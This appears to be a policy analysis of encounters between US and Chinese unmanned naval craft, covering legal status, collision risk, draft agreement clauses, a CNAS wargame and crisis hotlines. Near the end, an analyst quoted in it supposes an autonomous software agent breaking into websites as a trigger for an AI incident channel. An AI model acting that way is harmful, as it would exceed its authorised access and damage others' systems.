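Officers who meet an unknown vessel usually begin by calling it on the radio. If it has no crew and nobody ashore is relaying the channel, they will get no answer, which could mean a fault, a refusal or a craft not built to communicate by radio. In 2016 the Bowditch's crew could speak for the glider, but nobody could speak for the vehicle off Lombok, which the Lowy Institute's *No flag, no crew, no rights* places in a class of small drones with "no one to call". Under the US armed forces' handbook on naval law, in the copy that the U.S. Marine Corps publishes, a coastal state that doubts a ship's innocent purpose should tell it why and give it reasonable time to explain itself or change its conduct, but an unmanned craft may be unable to do either.

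A lost control link is harder for other ships to recognise. Chen and a co-author at the Chinese military's National Defense University warn in *The implications of military unmanned maritime vehicles on the international maritime security* (2025) that jamming, hijacking or capture can deprive operators of control. Depending on its programming, the craft may then hold its course, stop, circle or head for home, and any of these can look deliberate to another ship's crew. In July 2025, during a US Navy test off California, a drone boat stalled because of a software fault and a second drone boat ran into it. The cause was not a lost link, but the collision shows how quickly a stopped craft becomes an obstacle to other vessels, including those on its own side.

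The software can also misread what is around it. Chen expects confused or missing sensor data to cause collisions between crewed and unmanned vessels, and even mistaken attacks. A USV that mistakes a destroyer for a buoy may pass far too close, and one that mistakes a moving ship for a stationary one may hold its course when it should give way. To the other ship's crew, this looks like a challenge, because it would be one if a human were steering. There is no public case of this between American and Chinese vessels.

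Small craft create the opposite problem, because a ship's crew may not see them at all. The maker of the boat that filmed the destroyer off Luzon says its low profile often lets it escape detection. A low hull gives a weak radar echo, which waves can hide. Senior Captain Fan Jinfa, a former destroyer commander quoted by The Navalist, complained in 2016 that the glider could have struck a fast ship's bow or damaged its propeller. He was defending the glider's seizure, which had other purposes, but the hazard he described is real.

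Neither side can see the other underwater. A submarine crew relies mainly on listening, since active sonar would reveal the boat's position, and a glider makes very little noise. No accidental collision between a UUV and a submarine is publicly known, but British and French missile submarines collided in the Atlantic in 2009, so even much larger and noisier craft can fail to detect each other. A crew that felt an impact would have to guess the cause, and might suspect an attack. Chen cites Ukraine's claim to have disabled a Russian submarine with a UUV, which would be the first such attack if true.

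The last failure is human, because officers treat an empty craft in ways they would not treat a crewed ship. Chinese vessels tried to drive the Bowditch away in 2000 and 2002, and in 2002 fishing boats snagged its towed sonar array, but they did not seize the ship or its crew. In 2016 they seized the glider. China also gives fishermen life-changing rewards for finding foreign UUVs, according to *Underwater Drone Incidents Point to China's Expanding Intelligence Gathering*, published by the London defence institute RUSI. A rule that binds only the navy would therefore not cover fishermen, who have a strong reason to haul one aboard.

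Iran did much the same in 2022. That August, one of its ships began towing an American sail-powered drone in the Gulf but released it after US forces arrived. Days later, an Iranian frigate seized two more in the Red Sea and returned them the next day. Iran said the two drones had endangered shipping. DSIAC (2023), a Pentagon information centre, concluded that seizures of USVs had exposed a legal ambiguity that adversaries can exploit.

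### How much time a supervisor has

Suppose a USV at 25 knots and a destroyer at 20 knots are heading straight for each other. They close at 45 knots, or 0.75 nautical miles a minute. If the USV's software alerts a remote supervisor who needs two minutes to assess the situation, decide and send a command, the vessels will be 1.5 nautical miles closer by the time the command is sent.

| Distance when the supervisor is alerted | Time to collision | When the command arrives |
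|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 8 minutes | 6 minutes before collision |
| 3.5 miles | 4 minutes 40 seconds | 2 minutes 40 seconds before |
| 1.5 miles | 2 minutes | At the moment of collision |
| 1 mile | 1 minute 20 seconds | 40 seconds too late |
| 0.25 miles | 20 seconds | 1 minute 40 seconds too late |

The supervisor must therefore begin well before the vessels are 1.5 miles apart, because the USV still has to turn. If it needs two miles to turn and pass at a comfortable distance, the alert has to come at 3.5 miles. The two miles are an assumption, and the real figure depends on the craft, the sea and how close the captains are willing to pass. Each extra minute of delay, for instance because the supervisor is watching several craft, adds 0.75 miles.

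All of this assumes that one vessel has noticed the other. If neither detects the other until they are one mile apart, a remote supervisor cannot help, and either the USV's software or the destroyer's crew has to avoid the collision. The same is true at any distance if the link has failed. A promise that a human will supervise every unmanned vessel is little use in a close encounter unless it includes a detection range and a response time.

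During the same minutes, the destroyer's captain is trying to work out whether the craft is attacking. Ukraine has made fast explosive boats familiar to every navy, and Chen puts the price of one at about $250,000. When the craft is 1.5 miles away, the captain has two minutes to hail it, wait for a reply, fire a warning shot and decide whether to destroy it. In that time, a survey boat that has lost its link may behave exactly like an explosive boat on its final run.

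### Ship, warship or equipment

A foreign craft's legal status determines what a state that finds it may do to it. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) gives sovereign immunity to warships and to government ships on non-commercial service, so other states may not board, search or seize them. The convention does not define "ship", but it defines a warship as one that belongs to a state's armed forces, carries that state's external marks, and has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. The United States has not joined the convention but accepts most of it as customary law.

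Two lawyers at the US Naval War College, Kraska and Pedrozo (2016), set out the American case in *China's Capture of U.S. Underwater Drone Violates Law of the Sea* within a day or so of the seizure. They conceded that the glider was not a warship, because it had no crew, but argued that it was still a vessel. The COLREGs apply that word to every kind of watercraft "used or capable of being used as a means of transportation on water", and a vessel that a government uses for non-commercial purposes has immunity. They also wanted Washington to warn China that it would regard further interference with American survey ships as a hostile act, to which US forces could respond in self-defence.

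Yan Yan, of China's National Institute for South China Sea Studies, replied later that month in *The US Underwater Drone is not Entitled to Sovereign Immunity* (Yan, 2016). Yan agreed on the warship question but disputed the other half of the argument. The glider transports nothing, so Yan considers it a "machine", a "robot" or a "military device", with no immunity.

Yan has a point about the wording that Kraska and Pedrozo passed over. But the transport test gives odd results. A large UUV that carries mines is transporting something and would have immunity, while a harmless glider fitted with thermometers would not. Calling the glider equipment also doesn't give China a right to take it. Equipment can be state property, and Yan cites no rule that lets one navy collect another's property outside its own waters.

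The American position has since moved further. The 2017 edition of the handbook already called USVs and UUVs "sovereign immune craft". The 2022 edition lets the US Navy designate some of them as warships, with a commanding officer and crew who may both be elsewhere. Pedrozo, who had treated the missing crew as decisive in 2016, helped to explain the change in the Lieber Institute's *New Edition of The Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022). The reason is largely practical. Only warships may take part in hostilities at sea, so an armed USV needs either that status or a warship to launch it. The Newport Manual, a guide by naval lawyers described in Defense One (2023), likewise allows for unmanned warships. The handbook also covers unmanned systems "not classified as ships", so American lawyers too treat some unmanned systems as equipment.

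Valencia (2022) rejects the change in *The US is Trying to Unilaterally Shape the International Rules*, published by a Chinese think tank, arguing that calling a drone a warship does not make it one. He adds that UNCLOS requires a coastal state's consent for scientific research and research equipment in its EEZ. American lawyers answer that a military survey is not scientific research. Even if Valencia is right, his argument does little to support China in the 2016 case, because the glider was in the Philippine EEZ and consent would have had to come from the Philippines.

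Chinese experts do not all agree with Yan, either. Chen, who works at the China Institute for Marine Affairs in Beijing, thinks the question is unsettled and doubts that one status can fit every type of craft. But he accepts that military unmanned craft have extensive immunity under UNCLOS in most cases. He also notes that two Chinese statutes, on the coast guard and on maritime traffic safety, appear to count all types of UUV as ships and to require foreign ones to report when they enter China's territorial sea. If Chinese law already treats a UUV as a ship, a Chinese delegation will find it awkward to call an American one a device, which gives American lawyers their best argument.

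The find off Lombok shows how Yan's position could hurt China. According to the Lowy Institute, Indonesia may confiscate the craft if it is not a ship. If it is a government ship with immunity, Indonesia can only send it back and hold the owner's government responsible for any damage.

The two governments can agree on how to treat a craft without agreeing on its legal status. China returned the glider without conceding that it had immunity, and the United States did not give up its claim that it did. An agreement could require each side to return the other's craft within a fixed time and state that doing so does not affect either side's legal position.

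### Whether an empty craft makes incidents safer

Some people reasonably draw the opposite lesson from these cases. Nobody died in 2016, there were no prisoners to bargain over, and the affair ended within a week. The collision between an American reconnaissance aircraft and a Chinese fighter in 2001 killed a pilot and caused a much more serious crisis. After Iran shot down a large American drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would have been disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

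One set of wargames lends this view some support. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran games in which military officers responded to the loss of an aircraft, and they retaliated less forcefully when it had no crew. His games concerned aircraft, not vessels, and the players faced no public and no real enemy. The results are weaker evidence of what a president would do after a clash near Hainan than of how officers distinguish between the two kinds of loss. But in a wargame that RAND, an American research organisation, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended.

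The argument also leaves out how many incidents there will be. Suppose an incident with an unmanned craft is a quarter as likely to escalate as one with a crewed ship, but such incidents happen six times as often. The total risk is then one and a half times as high. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good ones, but there are reasons to expect incidents to become more frequent. Chen argues that leaders who don't have to fear casualties can approve bolder missions and use unmanned craft to test how much an opponent will tolerate. RSIS's *Strengthening Sino-US Maritime Crisis Management* (2024), a commentary that largely takes China's side, also predicts that wider use of such craft will increase friction, and recommends that the two countries develop norms for these encounters.

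A USV that hits a crewed destroyer at a combined speed of 45 knots can kill sailors on the destroyer, and their government will not care that the USV had no crew. In all the reassuring cases, the harm was to the unmanned craft. Those cases give good reason to expect restraint after the loss of a glider, but much less reason to expect it after a drone boat has killed somebody.

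## Writing rules for encounters with unmanned craft

Most of the rules for encounters between American and Chinese warships were written when every ship had people on the bridge. Much of the wording would work for unmanned craft if a definition or signal were added, but a few provisions require things that a vessel with no one aboard cannot do.

### Where the existing rules assume a crew

The COLREGs bind warships as well as merchant ships. Rule 5, which the U.S. Navy (2005) reprints in a manual for lookouts, requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, an article on the CNAS proposals, treats unmanned vessels as unable, by definition, to keep a constant lookout. That may be too strict, since a remote operator who watches cameras and listens through microphones arguably keeps a lookout, though it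 is harder to argue that software alone does. The navy's manual rates the trained human eye far above the most sophisticated equipment, but CNAS notes that human error is the most common cause of collisions at sea.

The lights that the COLREGs prescribe show which way a vessel is heading and whether it is fishing, towing or unable to manoeuvre, but none of them indicates that nobody is aboard. By day, crews hoist black shapes to signal some of the same things, and an unmanned craft would need a machine to hoist them. Rule 2 holds the "owner, master or crew" to account for neglect. A navy therefore cannot escape responsibility for a USV by putting nobody aboard, but the rule does not settle whether the USV's master is the remote operator, the officer who launched it or somebody else.

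CUES, which 21 navies approved in 2014, gives officers a common way to communicate. The U.S. Pacific Fleet describes a destroyer's crew practising it in the Yellow Sea by sounding five short blasts to signal danger and calling bridge to bridge on VHF channel 16, the international calling frequency. Both signals depend on somebody hearing and answering them. The code applies to a "naval ship", which includes warships, auxiliaries and submarines. In *Uncrewed but Confident*, Shugart (2024), a retired American submarine officer who also wrote the CNAS report, reads it as excluding unmanned vessels. CUES does mention unmanned aircraft, so its drafters had considered part of the problem.

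The gap matters most in the Rules of Behavior, which the two militaries wrote for each other. The preamble of the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Rules of Behavior* (2014) refers to encounters between "naval vessels and military aircraft of the two Sides". Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation that helped to fund the CNAS project, reports in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* that the memorandum's definitions come from UNCLOS and CUES. UNCLOS requires a warship to be "manned by a crew", so unmanned vessels seem to fall outside the memorandum.

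Shugart finds other gaps in the memorandum. Under its rules, commanders should not shine lights at the other ship's bridge or lasers at its personnel, but there is no equivalent rule against blinding an unmanned craft's sensors or jamming its control link. The communication rules depend on radios that an unmanned craft may not carry. The 2015 annex on encounters between aircraft is unclear about how an unmanned aircraft should avoid a collision, and gives little guidance for when two unmanned aircraft meet.

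Therefore, no US–China text clearly covers unmanned surface or underwater vehicles. The US Navy could designate such a craft as a warship under its 2022 handbook and claim that the rules apply to it, but nothing suggests that China would agree.

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency responsible for the COLREGs, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships, but this civilian code will not fill the gap in the rules. In early 2024 CNAS expected a voluntary version in 2025 and a mandatory one in 2028. The IMO later delayed both, and its 2025 timetable scheduled the voluntary code for adoption in May 2026 and the mandatory one to take effect in 2032.

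The code exempts warships, but a naval agreement could still borrow from it. The IMO's working group agreed that every autonomous ship should have a human master, who may be ashore but must be able to intervene. The same idea could be used to identify who is responsible for a USV. The exemption does not release warships from the COLREGs, so an unmanned warship has the same duty to avoid a collision as a crewed one.

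### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often manoeuvred dangerously close to each other, and aircraft flew low over the other side's ships. On 25 May 1972 the US Secretary of the Navy and the commander-in-chief of the Soviet Navy signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow. Under the agreement, ships must follow the collision regulations, and a ship watching another must stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision. Crews may not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship, or light up its bridge with searchlights. The agreement does not limit weapons or patrols. The two navies also agreed to use special signals, which American signal books still include, and to give three to five days' notice of actions that would endanger shipping or aircraft.

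Officers from both sides meet every year to review how the agreement is working. According to a Department of the Navy instruction, the first review, in May 1973, produced a protocol that extended some provisions to non-military ships. The rules apply to the US Navy, Coast Guard, Air Force and Army when they operate beyond the territorial sea. The two navies continued the reviews after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983.

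CNAS credits the agreement with reducing the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions. It is uncertain how much of the decline the agreement caused, because relations were already improving in 1972 and the navies had other reasons to be careful. The agreement also could not stop a government from ordering a deliberate collision. In February 1988, Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea in a dispute over the right to pass through Soviet territorial waters. Washington and Moscow settled that dispute in a separate text in 1989.

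The 1972 agreement has the same flaw as the Asian texts, because it defines aircraft as "manned". Shugart points out that the Russian pilot who brought down the American drone over the Black Sea would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew.

Some of the conditions that helped in 1972 are missing between the United States and China. The Soviet and American navies followed each other around the world, so both gained from restraint, but most American encounters with Chinese forces happen near China. The Diplomat's *US China Military Agreements Dodge Deep Differences* (2015) argues that the Rules of Behavior leave out the underlying dispute over American surveillance. Lincoln Daily News reported that China raised the surveillance flights during the 2014 negotiations and that the Americans replied that the flights would continue.

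*Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia* (Kühn and Williams, 2024) interprets China's official preference for "crisis prevention" over "crisis management" as another form of this complaint. Shugart thinks Beijing deliberately makes encounters look risky to discourage American operations. If he is right, safer encounters would deprive China of a way to discourage those operations, however well the rules are drafted.

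The Congressional Research Service's *President Obama's November 2014 Visit to China* describes the memorandum as non-binding. In a Brookings policy memo, Rush Doshi calls the US–China arrangements less detailed and less effective than the 1972 agreement. The arrangements leave out China's coast guard and its maritime militia, a force that works largely from fishing boats. Obama and Xi promised in 2015 to develop rules for coast guards, but none existed six years later.

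Doshi sees one condition improving, because the Chinese navy now operates far from home and shares the US Navy's interest in safe encounters there. Some Chinese commentators also saw value in the rules from the start. In *Breakthroughs in the US and China’s New Military Relations*, Zhang (2014) welcomed that year's two memoranda as a foundation for further work.

### Extending the US–China rules

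CNAS recommends writing rules so that each side can see when the other breaks them. A ship's crew can observe a craft's position, speed, lights and markings, and sometimes its weapons. They cannot tell whether it is autonomous, how it is programmed to respond to an attack or, often, who owns it. Inspections are unlikely to provide this information. Chinese experts tend to think verification favours the stronger side, according to CNAS, and China prefers to build trust before verification begins.

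Neither government has proposed the sample clauses that follow, and their figures are only starting points for bargaining. The first would bring unmanned craft into the existing memorandum:

> "Military vessel" and "military aircraft" include unmanned craft that a Side's armed forces own or control. The officer responsible for the mission has the duties of a commander. In peacetime, neither Side will blind such a craft's navigation sensors or jam its control link. This clause does not affect either Side's position on the legal status of such craft.

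The two militaries can adopt this without a treaty. The memorandum allows them to change its annexes by mutual consent, and the Department of Defense and its Chinese counterpart did so in 2015 to add the rules on aircraft. The definition would require little change from the United States, whose lawyers already claim immunity for unmanned craft, but it would make it harder for China to treat an American glider as an unidentified device. The ban on jamming would restrict both militaries, which have good reason to practise jamming each other's equipment.

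Either side could evade the clause by giving the work to someone else. China could send its coast guard or militia, and the United States could hire a company, as it did when Saildrone operated unmanned vessels for the Navy in the Gulf region. The words "or control" should cover a contractor, but the other side may not be able to prove who hired it. Radar and video would show a dangerous approach to an unmanned vessel. Jamming would be much harder to prove, because the craft's records might show only a lost signal, which a fault can also cause.

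If China refuses, CNAS wants the United States to apply the rules to its own craft and invite partners such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines to do the same. Shugart told Breaking Defense that this would be a small concession, because the US Navy would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. He acknowledges that China may become more suspicious if Washington acts first.

### Lights, radio and a signal for lost control

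A crew that recognises an unmanned vessel early will not mistake its silence for a refusal to answer. The COLREGs help here, because they allow governments to add special lights to warships if other sailors are unlikely to confuse them with the standard ones. A clause could use this freedom:

> An unmanned vessel on the surface will show an agreed light at night and an identification number by day. It will monitor channel 16, and its operators or software will answer a call within 60 seconds using agreed phrases.

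Remotely piloted and autonomous vessels should show the same light. The phrases could come from CUES, with additions such as "no crew aboard" and "I am changing course". On a remotely operated craft, a radio could relay the call to an operator ashore. CNAS asks only for working frequencies "as feasible", because small craft have little room for equipment.

Both navies would lose some concealment if their unmanned vessels had to show an identifying light, and concealment is often the reason for sending a small unmanned boat. The light would also show a fisherman or a hostile crew that nobody aboard will resist if they take the vessel. A crewed boat could show the light to disguise an attack, and other captains would then stop trusting it. A missing light or an unanswered call is easy to record, but the clause would not help in encounters with a submerged UUV.

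Losing control needs a signal of its own. Under the COLREGs, a vessel that cannot manoeuvre shows two red lights, one above the other. A drifting USV should do the same. But a USV that has lost its link may still be steering perfectly well by itself, and two red lights would then mislead other ships. For that case a clause could read:

> A surface craft that has had no contact with its operators for 15 minutes will switch on a second agreed light, broadcast a standard message and slow to 5 knots. It will not approach another vessel. Craft designed to operate without contact will signal only if they depart from their programmed mission.

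The last sentence is necessary because some craft work alone for days and would otherwise show the signal constantly. The rule also relies on the craft detecting its own error, which a faulty navigation system may prevent. A government that learns of the fault from other sources would have to notify the other government directly.

Showing this signal is riskier for the craft's owner than showing the ordinary light, because a navy that has been jamming the craft learns that the jamming worked and that the craft is now easier to seize. Neither side will accept the clause without some protection against seizure. A navy could also send a craft towards Hainan with the signal on and blame a fault. The craft's track would help expose this, since a craft that had really lost contact should not circle a submarine base or follow a destroyer. A missing signal is weaker evidence of bad faith, because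 the failure that cut the link may also have cut the power.

### Distances and zones

The 1972 agreement contains no minimum distance in yards or miles. Soviet negotiators had wanted fixed distances, but the Americans preferred to leave the judgement to captains. That judgement is harder to hand to software, which needs a number where a captain can work with the phrase "well clear". A clause for surface vessels might read:

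> Where traffic and weather allow, an unmanned vessel will stay at least one nautical mile from the other Side's warships and will not exceed 10 knots within three miles of them. A warship will stay at least 500 yards from an unmanned vessel. The COLREGs still determine which vessel gives way.

The speed limit matters as much as the distance. If a USV at 25 knots and a destroyer at 20 head straight for each other, they cover the two miles between the outer and inner limits in 2 minutes 40 seconds. If the USV slows to 10 knots, the destroyer's captain has four minutes. The clause would restrict both American craft that watch Chinese ships and Chinese craft that follow American carriers. It could also make narrow waters difficult to use.

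A captain could exploit the required distance by steering at an unmanned vessel to drive it out of an area, and a navy could station cheap boats around a reef to keep warships away. CNAS mentions another motive, provoking a craft to learn how its operators or software react. The clause should therefore forbid both sides from using the distances to block passage. Radar on both ships would record a breach, but each navy would probably blame the other for closing the gap unless they compared radar tracks.

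Crewed ships have not always kept their distance under the existing rules. In September 2018, with the Rules of Behavior in force, a Chinese destroyer came within about 45 yards of USS Decatur in the South China Sea. A minimum distance can prevent a misjudgement but will not stop a captain who has been ordered to get close.

CNAS also proposes areas where unmanned craft would operate without weapons. Shugart doubts that the two sides would agree on permanent locations, so he suggests that either or both militaries announce such areas in a crisis. It would be safer to require consent:

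> Either Side may propose an area of international waters in which both will operate only unarmed unmanned craft for up to 14 days. The area takes effect when the other Side accepts it. It does not close those waters to any vessel or aircraft.

*When Eagle Meets Dragon* shows why it matters that both sides consent to an unarmed zone. China has declared "exercise areas" and claimed to close them to foreign ships, although international law permits only a warning. If either side could create an unarmed zone alone, China might use that power to support similar claims, and the United States might announce a zone around a Chinese exercise.

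Near China, the clause would put the United States at a greater disadvantage, because Chinese forces could still rely on missiles and aircraft based ashore. Far from Asia, China could be at the greater disadvantage. Observers can see a missile launcher on a deck, but not a mine inside an unmanned underwater vehicle or explosives packed into a boat. A first agreement should therefore cover only surface craft and aircraft with visible weapons, although this would leave out some of the most dangerous craft.

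### Recovery and return

The 2014 memorandum already asks each side not to board or salvage the other's military vessels without explicit consent. If its definition had included unmanned craft, China's seizure of the American glider in 2016 would have been a clear breach. Extending the definition would help, but a separate clause is needed to say what happens after someone has picked up a craft:

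> A Side that recovers the other's unmanned craft outside its own territorial sea will report the recovery within 24 hours. It will not open the craft or copy its data, except to make explosives safe. If the owner claims the craft within three days, the finder will return it within seven days of the claim. Returning the craft does not affect either Side's legal position.

Under the clause, each navy would give up a chance to study the other's technology. China would also have to change its rewards for fishermen, perhaps by paying them to report a craft and leave it in the water. The owner would have to admit the craft was its own. Indonesia and the Philippines would not be parties, so the clause would not help with craft that drift into their waters.

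A finder could delay by claiming not to know whose craft it was, as China's defence ministry did in 2016. Visible markings and the duty to report would weaken that excuse. An owner could abuse the clause by sending cheap sensors towards a naval base and demanding each one back, so the negotiators may want to limit repeated cases. Secret copying of data would be harder to detect than a late return, and seals would reveal only a clumsy attempt, so both navies should encrypt their data whatever the agreement requires.

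### The CNAS exercise

CNAS tested its proposals in a tabletop exercise, in which players talk through a crisis instead of moving real forces. The exercise was part of a Washington workshop in 2023, soon after the Pentagon announced Replicator, its plan to field thousands of autonomous craft within two years. Founders Pledge had given $100,000 to the project, and another fund gave the same amount for the workshop. One participant thought the group spent more hours that day on confidence-building measures for unmanned craft than everyone combined had spent on them before.

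The players included current and former American policymakers, serving and retired senior officers, diplomats, academics and experts from leading AI companies. Some had recently taken part in unofficial talks with Chinese experts and shared their views of what Beijing might accept. Before the exercise, the participants discussed a draft of Shugart's paper, including clauses he wanted to change.

Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs wargaming at Stanford's Hoover Institution, developed the exercise with Shugart and ran it. In the scenario, set in 2030, China holds live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands, and the United States sends a carrier group to support the Philippines. Both sides have large numbers of unmanned craft in the air and at sea, and war seems close. Schneider divided the players into groups and told each group that different measures had been in place before the crisis. Each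 group then considered how events might unfold.

The measures came from Shugart's paper, whose options ranged from an American declaration to a negotiated agreement. The declaration would apply the existing rules to unmanned craft. A modest agreement would add such craft to the 2014 and 2015 texts and to CUES. The most ambitious option would include more exchange of information, a signal for craft out of control, areas for unarmed craft and a ban on nuclear weapons aboard unmanned craft.

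According to Breaking Defense, the players concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China rejected or later broke them. Predictable American craft would at least remove one source of accidents. But Shugart concludes from the exercise that the rules may be ineffective in a severe crisis, because either government might set them aside.

He also sees a possible benefit in that freedom. A government under pressure could destroy an unmanned craft as a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, a step that shows resolve without killing anyone. A strict rule protecting the craft might leave leaders to choose between doing nothing and attacking a crewed ship. CNAS therefore recommends that either side be able to exempt its unmanned craft from every measure except the nuclear ban, at any time and for as long as it needs. This makes the agreement easier to sign,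 but the rules may be suspended when an accident would do the most harm. Requiring a public announcement of each exemption would at least warn captains on both sides.

The exercise is useful for finding weak clauses, but it provides little evidence of how the clauses would work at sea. A mostly American group had to guess how Chinese leaders would behave, and Shugart helped design the test of his own proposals. Because there were only a few groups, differences between their results could have come from the players as easily as from the measures. Negotiators would learn more from a second exercise that used the same clauses and scenario with Chinese participants.

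### Counting unsafe encounters

The rules could be judged by whether unsafe encounters fall, but the published figures are a poor baseline. In 2018 the US Pacific Fleet said it had recorded 18 unsafe or unprofessional encounters with Chinese forces since 2016. The Pentagon's later figure of more than 180 covers only "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft, and it rises to nearly 300 when allied aircraft are included. The two counts use different labels and cover different forces, so they do not show a tenfold increase. Neither gives the number of encounters that involved unmanned vessels.

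Chinese researchers count American reconnaissance flights instead. The South China Sea Probing Initiative, a research group in Beijing, reported about 1,000 of them over the South China Sea in 2023. Each government also decides what to release, and the Pentagon published videos with its 2023 figures to support its case against Beijing.

The two militaries should therefore agree on what to count before the rules take effect. They could record the time, radar tracks and any signals for every approach within one nautical mile that involves an unmanned vessel, and compare their records at MMCA meetings. They would also need to measure how much unmanned craft are used. If unsafe encounters double while the craft's days at sea triple, the number of encounters per day at sea has fallen by a third, although the press will report an increase. Neither navy is likely to reveal its exact number of days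 at sea, but each could give a range.

A single year with few unsafe encounters would be weak evidence that the rules work. If such encounters occur independently at an average of four a year, about 24 per cent of years will have two or fewer by chance. The negotiators could learn sooner from the share of radio calls answered within 60 seconds and the number of days each side takes to return a recovered craft. They can test radio response times in a joint drill before any incident happens.

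## Warning the other government when an unmanned system fails

A nearby captain can learn from lights and radio calls that an unmanned craft has failed, but those signals do not reach officials in Beijing or Washington, who may hear of a collision hours later and have to guess what it means. The government that owns the craft would have to tell the other government about the failure. The two presidents have had a secure telephone line since 1998 and the two defence ministries since 2008, but Chinese leaders have seldom answered in a crisis.

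### Unanswered calls

On the morning of 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter and an American EP-3 reconnaissance aircraft collided near Hainan. The fighter's pilot died, and the EP-3 made an emergency landing on the island with 24 people aboard. According to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026), the Chinese foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer a call from the American ambassador in Beijing, Admiral Joseph Prueher. China held the crew for 11 days.

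The Chinese balloon that entered American airspace in late January 2023 was an unmanned craft. On 3 February the Chinese foreign ministry said it was a civilian airship that had drifted off course. US forces shot it down the next afternoon. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin then tried to call his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, over the defence telephone link, but Wei refused the call. His ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue.

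Freeman and McFarland describe other failures to communicate in a crisis. In 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days. Nobody seems to have used the defence link when China seized the glider in 2016. In 2022 neither Austin nor General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, could reach his counterpart during Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. The main exception was in autumn 2020, when Milley used the link to assure a Chinese general that President Trump was not planning to manufacture a crisis before the election.

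Chinese officials can be slow to respond partly because those below the top leadership have little authority to speak for their government, and may be accused of foreign influence if they talk directly to foreigners. They wait until the leaders have settled on a position, which can take days. Many Chinese leaders also believe that hotlines encourage the United States to take more risks near China, as a seatbelt might encourage a speeding driver. Some Chinese strategists see a crisis as a chance to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassurance would waste. Hu Bo of Peking University adds that China, as the weaker military power, cannot risk being as open as the United States.

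Chinese experts take accidents seriously. Zhang Tuosheng (2025), a researcher at the Grandview Institution in Beijing, thinks air and sea incidents are more dangerous than they used to be. Song Zhongping, a military commentator, told Global Times that the two militaries should refine their rules regularly and communicate better (*China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026).

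The reasons for silence also apply less to some calls than to others. In 2001 and 2023 the Americans wanted a conversation before Chinese leaders had decided what to say. In 2020 Milley was offering information that those leaders wanted. A warning that one's own craft has failed resembles the 2020 call because the recipient gets information without having to give anything up. But one successful call is weak evidence, and it does not show that China would send such a warning about its own craft.

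### The defence telephone link

The United States and China agreed on the defence telephone link in February 2008, after years of American requests. In 2015 they added video calls, as well as an annex on crisis communication to their 2014 memorandum on notifying each other of major military activities. The annex allowed the link to be used for these notifications. The memorandum is non-binding, so a minister can decline a call without breaching it. Beijing suspended the link along with other military contacts in 2022, and the two militaries have made little use of it since agreeing to reopen it, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*.

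In September 2026 the two governments agreed to conclude a new memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible", and they are now negotiating it. The obvious place to draft it is a working group on crisis communication that the two defence ministries set up in 2020. Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026) reports that the group met for the fourth time on 2–3 November 2026 in Washington. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese. They discussed "additional channels" for managing crises, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), but neither government has published details.

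The delay appears to come from Washington. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, relaying a South China Morning Post story of 16 November, reported that Beijing had proposed the memorandum and was keen on it, while the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope. Beijing might not use the memorandum once it is signed, however. Freeman and McFarland argue that Beijing values negotiating these arrangements as a way to repair relations, then leaves them unused in the next crisis. Still, the memorandum is the best available place for warnings about unmanned craft because its scope is open. Neither side had announced a signing by December.

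The two governments could also discuss such warnings under the MMCA. Its delegations held their second working group meeting of 2026 and the annual plenary in Shanghai on 18–20 November, and agreed on topics for 2027. The Chinese navy's announcement, as Global Times reported it, does not list those topics.

### The incident channel of September 2026

Each government devoted one sentence to the incident channel in its account of the Washington summit. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists an agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House version, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026), uses "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence. Neither sentence defines an incident, names the agencies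 at each end of the channel or describes what a message should contain.

The two texts do not mention military systems either, and the circumstances suggest the negotiators had civilian software in mind. The channel came out of talks between finance and trade officials. The Chinese ministry lists the military memorandum separately, after its eight numbered items. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger was an autonomous software agent breaking into websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings gave the example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson considered incidents that affect nuclear command, but no one in the VOA article mentioned vessels.

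A naval officer whose unmanned underwater vehicle has gone missing therefore cannot assume that he can use the channel. He could argue that the loss was an AI incident if faulty navigation software caused it, but a dead battery would not count as one.

There is also no public sign that the channel works yet. On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to set up, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit included a promise of closer cooperation on AI, as NDTV reported in *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but by December neither government had announced that the channel was open.

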